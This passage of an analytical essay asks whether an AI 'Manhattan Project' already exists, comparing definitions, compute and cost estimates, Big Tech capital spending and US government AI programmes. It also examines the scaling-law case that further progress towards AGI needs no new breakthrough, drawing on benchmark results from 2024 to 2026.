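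Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, get a similar result for superintelligence. The more certain governments are that it can be built, the worse they must think losing control would be before they will pause. In the model, racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether the technology can be built. For two evenly matched rivals and a winner-takes-all prize, the formulas imply that when σ is 0.2, each will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be at least 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. When σ is 0.1, that threshold doubles to 1.6. For a state to pause even while its rival races, the threshold is 2.2 when σ is 0.2 and 8.9 when σ is 0.1. The model has only two players and a single decision, so its exact figures mean little.

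The early history of the bomb fits this pattern only roughly. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that physicists were still publishing important results on fission when estimates of the critical mass ranged, in 1939–40, from one pound to 44 tons. American scientists began to conceal their work around 1940, as success started to look possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues also say that by 1942 the uncertainty had fallen so much that the United States could accurately forecast when it would finish the bomb. That overstates the change, since estimates of the material needed were still rising in 1943.

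Their missile example favours openness. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans to give up the race. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961, when the United States learned the true count, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than a thousand. A reliable public count might have spared both sides much of this buildup.

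Public evidence can also start a race between close rivals, as when the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme he had let drift. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing ground tended to choose unsafe development, even when they personally bore the risk. Their prior willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their choices.

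AI is also harder to count than missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often off target, so two governments could each conclude from the same results that it was ahead. A measure of the runway would show the state of the science but not what any particular rival was doing with it. In 1942 the Americans correctly believed that a bomb was possible but mistakenly thought that Germany was ahead. Einstein, who had written to Roosevelt about the danger in 1939, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

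## What counts as an effort of that size, and whether one already exists

Governments would have to agree on what a crash programme looks like before they could watch for one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The label can refer to at least six things: the share of national income spent, a government's decision to start the work, the pooling of private resources, secrecy, urgency, and a single defined goal. The Manhattan Project had all six, but an AI programme might have only some. People who disagree about whether an AI Manhattan Project exists are often applying different tests.

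A Manhattan-scale effort is a public or private programme that spends 0.4% of GDP, the bomb project's peak share, on one urgent technical goal. A national project is an AGI programme that a government starts or directs, whatever its size.

### The competing definitions

Levin and Maas admitted that there is no sharp line, but very roughly, they would count a programme with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. They expected that only a few wealthy states, and no private companies, could afford one. They also calculated that the Manhattan Project's wartime share of GDP would have been about $80 billion a year in 2020. Ordinary big science projects cost far less. They put the LIGO detector at under $33 million a year, the Human Genome Project at about $400 million, ITER, an international fusion reactor, at just under $2 billion, and the International Space Station at $11–15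 billion. These projects had clear goals, but none had the strategic urgency that Levin and Maas consider essential.

Their threshold of 10 to 100 times the size of existing projects made sense when those projects were tiny, but it is absurdly high now. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. Ten to a hundred times that is $2.2–22 trillion, and the upper figure is about two thirds of US GDP. Much of Amazon's spending has nothing to do with AGI, but even if only a sixth of it counted, the threshold would be about $370 billion to $3.7 trillion. The $80 billion figure is still more reasonable, although states are no longer the only ones able to spend that much.

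*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, defines such a project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates private AI resources such as compute, and in which total investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. It leaves open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private firms. This is the most usable of the definitions because its threshold for size does not change as the AI industry grows. It excludes any private build-out, however large, and any small government laboratory.

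On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user, Anthony (2020), asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The question groups a secret weapons programme with a televised civilian one. The median forecast was November 2027 in autumn 2025. In a 2026 forecast it was February 2028, with a range from July 2026 to July 2033. Forecasters on the same site put the first general AI system at November 2030 and gave only an 11% chance that its developers would belong to a government project. Perhaps they expect a government to launch a project but a company to finish first, or expect the project to pay companies without absorbing them. The answers also need not be consistent, because 91 people forecast the launch date and about 1,900 forecast the arrival of general AI.

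Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has two questions with explicit thresholds. *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* requires a government to put at least $10 billion, or the equivalent, into a single AI project. The project need not be secret, and nationalising a laboratory worth more than $10 billion would also count. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* takes its conditions from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a US government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The question requires that at least 200 researchers move to a secure site, that the project be mainly for national security, and that it spend a trillion dollars on compute.

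| Test | Levin and Maas | Berg and Ho | Manifold: public project | Manifold: AGI before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10–100 times existing projects | About 0.4–0.8% of GDP a year | $10 billion | $1 trillion of compute |
| Government initiative | Expected, perhaps through private firms | Required (US) | Required (US or China) | Required (US) |
| Pooling of private resources | Not required | Required | One way to qualify | At least 200 researchers on one site |
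| Secrecy | Possible | Left open | Not required | Secure site |
| Urgency | Essential | Political support assumed | Not required | National security purpose |
| Goal | AGI | AGI, by way of much larger training runs | Any goal related to AI | AGI |

The two Manifold thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. Traders gave the first a 59% chance of being met by 2028 and the second a 40% chance before 2029, though few people had traded on the first. One trader called the trillion-dollar condition a very high bar. Another pointed out that such projects tend to be secret, so a "no" verdict would be open to dispute. Any definition that includes covert projects has this problem.

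### What a pooled American effort could buy

Using their definition, Berg and Ho estimated that a national project could complete a training run (the computation that sets a model's parameters) of up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the largest run known when they wrote, and nearly 10,000 times that used to train GPT-4.

Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year. They put the Apollo-era share at 0.8%, or $244 billion, and use this larger sum for their calculation. But the 0.8% covers NASA's whole budget. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo itself at 0.4%, so a project the size of either programme would have about $122 billion a year.

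They then convert money into compute, assuming three years of investment and a training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 excludes the fifth of the budget spent on things other than hardware. The bracket adds up three annual purchases, with each year's chips giving 30% more computing per dollar than the previous year's. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the time, performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. The chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and the final 2 accounts for using a less precise number format that runs twice as fast.

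With $122 billion a year, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is still about 150 times the compute used to train Grok 3, so halving the budget does not change the general conclusion.

A second estimate starts from what American companies were already buying. Berg and Ho multiply Nvidia's data-centre revenue by the US share of the world's AI compute and allow for four years of depreciation. This gives about $99 billion of hardware suitable for training in the United States in mid-2025. Projecting the trend forward adds an average of about $230 billion a year. Together, the existing and new hardware would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts faster chips by how many H100s they replace. Running it all for 100 days would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two estimates.

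The second route needs no new money, because it gathers chips that companies would own anyway under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold each year, so pooling would add roughly one year's growth. On the same trend, a run 500 times the size of Grok 3 would arrive about four and a half years after it, in the second half of 2029, so finishing one by the end of 2027 would be nearly two years early.

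The other obstacle Berg and Ho examined was electricity. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by 27 million chips, by the 40% utilisation and by 1.1 for cooling and other overheads gives about 15 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Berg and Ho assume that efficiency improves by 40% a year, which lowers the requirement to 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts.

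An earlier Epoch report found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build. Berg and Ho think a government could avoid the wait. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and a government could direct enough of it to one site under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president put federal orders first. Berg and Ho estimate that the power plant would cost about $8 billion, a small part of the budget. The government could also enlarge a site already under construction, such as Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants. The Manhattan Project had comparable powers and used the highest priority rating to get materials ahead of other wartime programmes.

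Berg and Ho acknowledge weaknesses in their calculation. The most likely trigger for a national project might be a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of Nvidia's chips just when the project needed them. The calculation also ignores the rise in chip prices that a sudden surge in demand would cause. Some of the work must be done in sequence, because developers test each increase in scale with smaller experiments before they risk a large run. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, took longer and more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason. A project with two and a half years to prepare a run hundreds of times larger than any before it would have little time for such tests.

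These limits affect how soon the compute would be ready. Berg and Ho do not try to answer whether a run of that size would produce AGI, which depends on how much further scaling improves models.

### What private companies already spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta now forecast combined capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). In February the forecast was about $650 billion, some 60% more than the previous year according to Day and Bang's *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (2026), which implies about $410 billion for 2025. The four companies now spend more in a day than ITER was due to spend in a year.

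Comparing these sums with the Manhattan Project requires a current GDP figure. Berg and Ho's $122 billion implies an American economy of about $30.5 trillion in mid-2025. *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (The Ritz Herald, 2026) reports that GDP in current dollars was growing at an annual rate of 5.6% in the third quarter of 2026. If it had grown at about that rate since mid-2025, it would have reached roughly $32.5 trillion, and the Manhattan Project's share would be about $130 billion a year. *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the estimate of the quarter's real growth was later raised from 3.4% to 4.3%, but this adds only about 0.2% to total GDP.

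| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Share of US GDP | Other things the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 0.68% | Computing rented to other firms |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 0.60–0.63% | Search, YouTube, advertising, cloud services |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 0.52% | Office software, Windows, cloud services |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.42–0.45% | Ranking posts and targeting advertisements |
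| All four | $720–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% | |

Together the four companies are spending more than five times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, and each of them exceeds it alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion, bringing the five-company total to as much as $828 billion. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* describes the four companies' 2026 total as roughly three times what they spent two years earlier. That puts their 2024 spending at about $240 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, which was already double the wartime share when the congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project.

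The comparison overstates the companies' effort, because the Manhattan Project's money went to one purpose. The companies' capital spending covers land, buildings, generators, networking equipment and chips, in the United States and many other countries. Most of it goes to AI, but much of that AI serves customers, sorts posts or chooses advertisements, and none of the companies' totals separates out research towards AGI. Some of the increase in spending reflects higher prices, and Meta attributed an earlier rise in its forecast to more expensive components. But the comparison also understates the companies' effort, because capital spending excludes researchers' salaries and the running costs of data centres, while the wartime total included wages and operations.

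If the four companies count as one effort, about 18% of their spending would have to go towards AGI to match the Manhattan Project's share, which seems quite possible. Matching it would be much harder for a single company. Amazon would need to devote about 59% of its capital spending to AGI, Alphabet 63%, Microsoft 76% and Meta 90%. But Amazon rents much of its new capacity to other firms, and the other three need theirs for large existing businesses. A Manhattan-scale effort must have one urgent goal, and by that definition the industry as a whole probably spends enough, but it is hard to show that any one company does.

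The division between research and ordinary business can change, however, since a chip used to answer customers' questions today could help train a model next month. Berg and Ho's second route depends on this, because it assumes that a government could redirect hardware bought for many purposes to a single training run.

Private finance also has limits that a wartime treasury does not. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning that they spent more on investment than their operations brought in. On 30 October, partly because of worries about this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Unlike Groves, these companies have to persuade shareholders, and they can keep going for as long as lenders and investors expect a return. Several banks expect AI-related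 spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

### Programmes that carry the label

Governments have started or endorsed several AI programmes that invite the comparison. The table sets the three best-known American ones against the six tests.

| Test | Stargate | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP | About 0.4% a year, if its backers spend what they announced | About 0.003% | None to speak of |
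| Government initiative | Private, with a White House launch | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling of resources | Several investors, one AI developer | National laboratories, with industry and universities | Coordinates policy between agencies |
| Secrecy | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Public programme | Public task force |
| Urgency | Commercial competition | Rivalry with China | Fear of not being first |
| Single defined goal | Data centres for OpenAI | Faster scientific discovery | A report to the president |

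Stargate comes closest in planned spending. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced it at the White House in January 2025, and said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. That is an average of $125 billion a year, almost exactly the Manhattan Project's wartime share of GDP. Its first site was Abilene, which Berg and Ho suggest a government might enlarge. But Stargate's investors are private, and it pools capital for one developer without combining the compute of OpenAI's rivals, so it fails Berg and Ho's conditions of government initiative and consolidation.

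The Genesis Mission has the clearest official claim to being a Manhattan Project for AI, but it falls furthest short on size. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI, in which the Department of Energy links its supercomputers and data to a platform for running experiments. The news site CoinGeek, citing UPI, gives it a budget of $1 billion, half of it from the Japanese government, and repeats UPI's comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Even if the department spent the whole sum in one year, its share of GDP would be less than a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's. The sum is also only a tenth of Manifold's $10 billion threshold.

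The Genesis Mission also has a different purpose, which is to use AI to study subjects such as fusion, critical minerals, biotechnology and semiconductors. It could succeed completely without bringing the government any closer to building AGI, except insofar as better chips or faster research helped the companies that are trying to build it. The mission does have something those companies lack, the department's 17 national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites, but for now the laboratories' role is to apply AI to science.

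The Super Intelligence Force is less of a crash programme than its name suggests. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, five days after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains that the new term keeps the old legal definition for now. The term therefore does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

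Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, alongside the head of the Federal Trade Commission and senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. They have 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, they will study risks to banking, energy, transport, agriculture and the water supply, and consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that they will recommend what role the federal government should play. So the Force might propose a national project, but it is not one itself. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and her Democratic colleague Josh Gottheimer asked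 whether it would produce any concrete protections.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but federal policy in 2026 has favoured cooperation with companies over taking control of them. An executive order published in June commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). CoinGeek reports that developers may choose to give officials up to 30 days to examine a new model before release. Neither measure moves chips, staff or money into a government programme.

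China's published policy leans more towards the state than America's. The RAND Forecasting Initiative contrasts the American action plan of July 2025, which relies on private enterprise, with the plan China published three days later, which emphasises state-led development and international standards. A state can direct an industry while the work remains spread across many firms and aimed at many uses, and neither plan is evidence of a single project to build AGI. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought both countries' official interest was mostly in AI below human level. None of this rules out a covert Chinese programme, but while state leadership is documented, a budget, a pooled stock of compute and a deadline for AGI are not.

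### The objection that a private build-out is the opposite

Adam Tooze, an economic historian who writes for the Financial Times, thinks the comparison is misleading whatever the sums involved. He describes the Manhattan Project as the ideal case of state industrial policy run by technical experts, and says it began the era of large, government-funded university research. Today's drive for AGI came out of Silicon Valley after the Cold War, when research budgets had moved from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first funded it from their own cash reserves, then tied it to Wall Street as the race intensified. Its main figures are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, while those behind the bomb were scientists, soldiers and officials. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk and ask for regulation, he says, people immediately suspect them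 of trying to protect their market position.

An opinion piece in the newspaper Mint calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for a similar reason. The US government started the bomb project, oversaw all of it, and afterwards controlled the technology and tried to limit its spread. The piece also claims that the government understood exactly what science it was dealing with, but the failure of the plutonium gun design showed that its understanding was incomplete.

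Private companies also helped build America's nuclear weapons. DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford, and Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, much of which he notes went to private contractors. The difference is that the government chose the goal, paid the bills and owned the result, whereas Amazon and Alphabet choose their own goals, answer to shareholders, and will sell what they build to anyone who may lawfully buy it.

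The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the United States already has a national project. It has less force against the claim that the effort is already Manhattan-scale, because that claim is about how much money goes to one goal, not who provides it. But ownership still affects how the work is done. Groves could send partly enriched uranium from one plant to feed another because all the plants belonged to the same programme. Google, OpenAI and Meta compete, so each repeats much of the others' work and keeps its best results to itself. Berg and Ho estimate that in 2025 the largest American developer had only roughly a fifth to a quarter of the compute that a pooled project would have had.

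## The view that no breakthrough remains

Berg and Ho's training run, 500 times the size of Grok 3, would be worth its price only if known methods lead to AGI once they have enough compute. Some people who build AI systems think this is true. In Levin and Maas's terms, the field is already on the runway, and it needs only more chips and the kind of improvements that AI engineers already make every year. Most who hold this view think progress still needs some new ideas, but they expect those ideas to be small and well-funded teams to find them more or less on time.

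### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

The argument began as a reading of the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes four fields in which researchers had tried to build human knowledge into their programs. Chess programmers encoded what good players understand about the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a DARPA-sponsored speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used more computation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

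Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers whose projects last a few years treat the available compute as fixed, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program, and at first it does help. Later, much more compute becomes available, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialised ones. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

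This history is good evidence that general methods work best, but weaker evidence that all the necessary ideas have been found. Somebody had to find each of those methods, and extra compute would have done much less before they did. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can", but did not claim that anyone had built them.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied a formula. A language model reads text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, for a model of the best size for its compute budget C,

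L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Loss followed the same form for parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and for training data, with 0.095. The compute law held across eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since a model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and the same number of parameters.

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.89, whatever the starting point. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Levin and Maas wanted to know whether anyone had a tested rule connecting resources with performance, and this is one, though the returns are poor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest sizes they tried, but they expected it to flatten eventually.

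*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made one wrong recommendation, which was to spend extra compute mainly on bigger models and add data slowly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. A 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, trained on four times as much data, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute. This supports the case that the remaining work is engineering, because a large gain came from rebalancing model size and data with existing techniques.

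The formula predicts loss, but only experience with actual models can show which abilities a lower loss brings. The first large test was OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind and more than a hundred times as many as the largest in the scaling study. The researchers did not train it on particular tasks but put a few examples in the prompt, and it sometimes came close to systems trained specially for the task. It still struggled on some tests.

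### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned the trend into a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also makes the case for a government project. He treats improvements as if they were extra compute. If a better algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute, he counts one order of magnitude, just as he would for a training run ten times larger. Orders of magnitude are logarithms, so he can add them up.

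| Source of gain | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–23 | Forecast from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (not in the total) | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The compute figures come from public estimates, which put GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Efficiency is harder to measure because the leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. In image recognition, where the record is public, the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Aschenbrenner thinks the efficiency of language models has improved at a similar pace.

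Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean changes that let a model use abilities it already has. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Raters liked a small model with this training as much as a model more than 100 times larger without it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, improved results on mathematical problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, saw the success rate of one GPT-4 base model on its agent tasks rise from 5% to nearly 40% as developers improved its later training and its tools. Aschenbrenner has no common scale for these gains, so he leaves them out of the sum, but he thinks they matter roughly as much as the others.

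He then compares the total with the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a jump he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school pupil. If the four years after GPT-4 add roughly as many orders of magnitude, they should produce a similar jump, which could reach AGI. By AGI he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher, a lower bar than matching people at nearly every cognitive task.

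The comparison of jumps is the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, every increase of five orders of magnitude in compute multiplies the loss by 0.56, but the law doesn't imply that the second reduction adds as much ability as the first. For that, Aschenbrenner relies on his experience of four years of GPT models and on an analogy with schoolchildren that he calls flawed.

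Benchmarks give him better support. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021), which introduced a set of high-school competition problems, argued that scaling alone would be impractical and that strong results would probably need new algorithmic advances. The best score on MATH rose from about 5% to 50% within roughly a year and had passed 90% by 2024. Size was not the whole explanation, since Google's Minerva reached 50% partly by answering each question 64 times and taking the most common answer, but few people would call that method a breakthrough.

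### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on solving a problem that nobody had publicly solved in 2024. Developers were running out of internet text, and he warned that "without something new here, this paradigm will (at least naively) run out". AlphaGo had become better than any human at Go by first imitating expert games and then playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner hoped language models would learn in a similar way, and he called finding an equivalent method for them a key research problem.

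Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced later that year with o1, solved much of it. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and let it write a long chain of steps. When the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to reason that way again. The model's correct solutions also serve as new training data.

The writer Benjamin Todd built his March 2025 argument around this method. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that he identified four drivers of progress and expected all of them to keep working until 2028. One is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text and which the scaling laws describe. The others are reinforcement learning for reasoning, more compute for thinking about each question, and agent scaffolding, the software that gives a model memory and tools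 and lets it act, check the result and try again.

The four drivers reinforce one another. For example, suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of such tasks, while one that is right 99% of the time finishes about 60%. Better reasoning can therefore turn an agent that almost always fails into a useful one without any change to the scaffolding.

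Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough or engineering affects how many more breakthroughs to expect. All their ingredients were old. Reinforcement learning (RL) goes back decades, AlphaGo had used it to beat the world's best Go players, and users had been asking models to write out their steps since 2022. Aschenbrenner guessed beforehand that "a small amount of RL" might be enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a comparable model a few months after o1, using a fairly simple version of the training process.

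However, the recipe had not worked on earlier models, because they reached the right answer too seldom to give training much to reinforce. Pretraining alone could hardly have taught the skill, because people rarely publish a month of private reasoning. Aschenbrenner expected the skill to need "a new kind of training", and acknowledged that even a simple fix might turn out to be a paradigm shift.

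Reasoning models resemble implosion at Los Alamos, an idea that was already two years old when a well-funded team made it work. On balance they look more like engineering than a breakthrough, since the old recipe had mainly lacked a reliable enough base model, which scaling supplied. If so, language models have advanced from GPT-2 to the systems of 2026 without a breakthrough, and it is reasonable to expect further progress without one.

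If they count as a breakthrough, at least one more may be needed before AGI. But the idea came from laboratories with large budgets, at about the time the shortage of text began to matter. Aschenbrenner thinks this is typical of algorithmic progress, in which individual discoveries look random but the long-run rate is steady. If he is right, funding produces new ideas on average, although it can't guarantee a particular one.

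Leaders of AI labs became more confident soon after reasoning models appeared. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that month that he was "more confident than I've ever been that we're close to powerful capabilities".

Only Altman's remark is about method. Levin and Maas found almost no laboratory willing to make such a claim in 2020. Amodei's remark is about timing and does not rule out a new idea along the way. But in an earlier podcast interview, which Aschenbrenner quotes, he said of the shortage of data, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker."

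Some of their staff go further. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most purpose-built systems. Alex Albert, who works on the company's relations with users, commented that "btw robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). All three men have a commercial interest in sounding confident. But Todd finds that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

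### The results that support it

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) for the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen, the test consists of 240 jobs that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork. The median price was $200, and the jobs took an average of 29 hours. The AI receives the brief and the files, a budget, and up to 24 hours. Professionals then judge whether its work is as good as the freelancer's.

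In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the jobs. The record rose to 15.8% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November, when Fable 5.2 led and the next model scored 21.3%. The record doubled four times in thirteen months, a pace that cannot last because the score cannot pass 100%. AI did best at sound effects, logos, reports and gathering data. It did worst on jobs where many files have to be consistent with one another, such as architectural drawings, and it often failed at programming jobs too.

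Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Models scored about 2% on it in late 2024, 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The gap between his forecast and the results was typical of the forecasts he scored in October 2026.

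| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
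| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress more than AI experts did. Todd says he made his own errors mainly because he assumed that the faster progress of 2024 might fade, and because he did not appreciate that on a steady exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

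Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, when the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Predictions one year ahead were fairly accurate, while the longer-range ones in Todd's collection had the largest errors.

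The mathematical results are the most direct evidence on whether new ideas are needed. Todd had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original insights, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-class problem by the end of 2027. The gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics, where a system can check its own work. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, which counts against the argument that known methods can only recombine existing answers.

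Fast progress is evidence that the field is not stuck, but it is only indirect evidence that no new idea was involved. Anthropic's score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but the ranking does not reveal whether the company scaled up a known method or discovered something new and kept it secret. Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to guard their algorithms and diverge as a result.

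### Data, power and money

The objection about data follows from the scaling laws. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If both grow at the same rate, as Chinchilla's developers recommended, tokens must grow as the square root of compute, so a run 100 times larger needs ten times the text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and Aschenbrenner estimates that Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Doubling the text allows only four times the compute. Developers can reuse text, but after about sixteen passes, more repetition adds almost nothing.

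Reasoning models weaken this objection but do not remove it. They generate good data wherever a computer can check an answer, which covers mathematics and much of programming. Business strategies and essays are much harder to check automatically, so progress on them may depend on how well skills learned in checkable subjects transfer. The evidence so far is encouraging, since AI has improved at writing reports as well as at mathematics, but nobody has found a law that predicts this transfer as scaling laws predict loss.

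Electricity looks like a less serious obstacle over the next few years. Berg and Ho concluded that a government could power a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, although their conclusion depends on the government using emergency powers that private companies lack.

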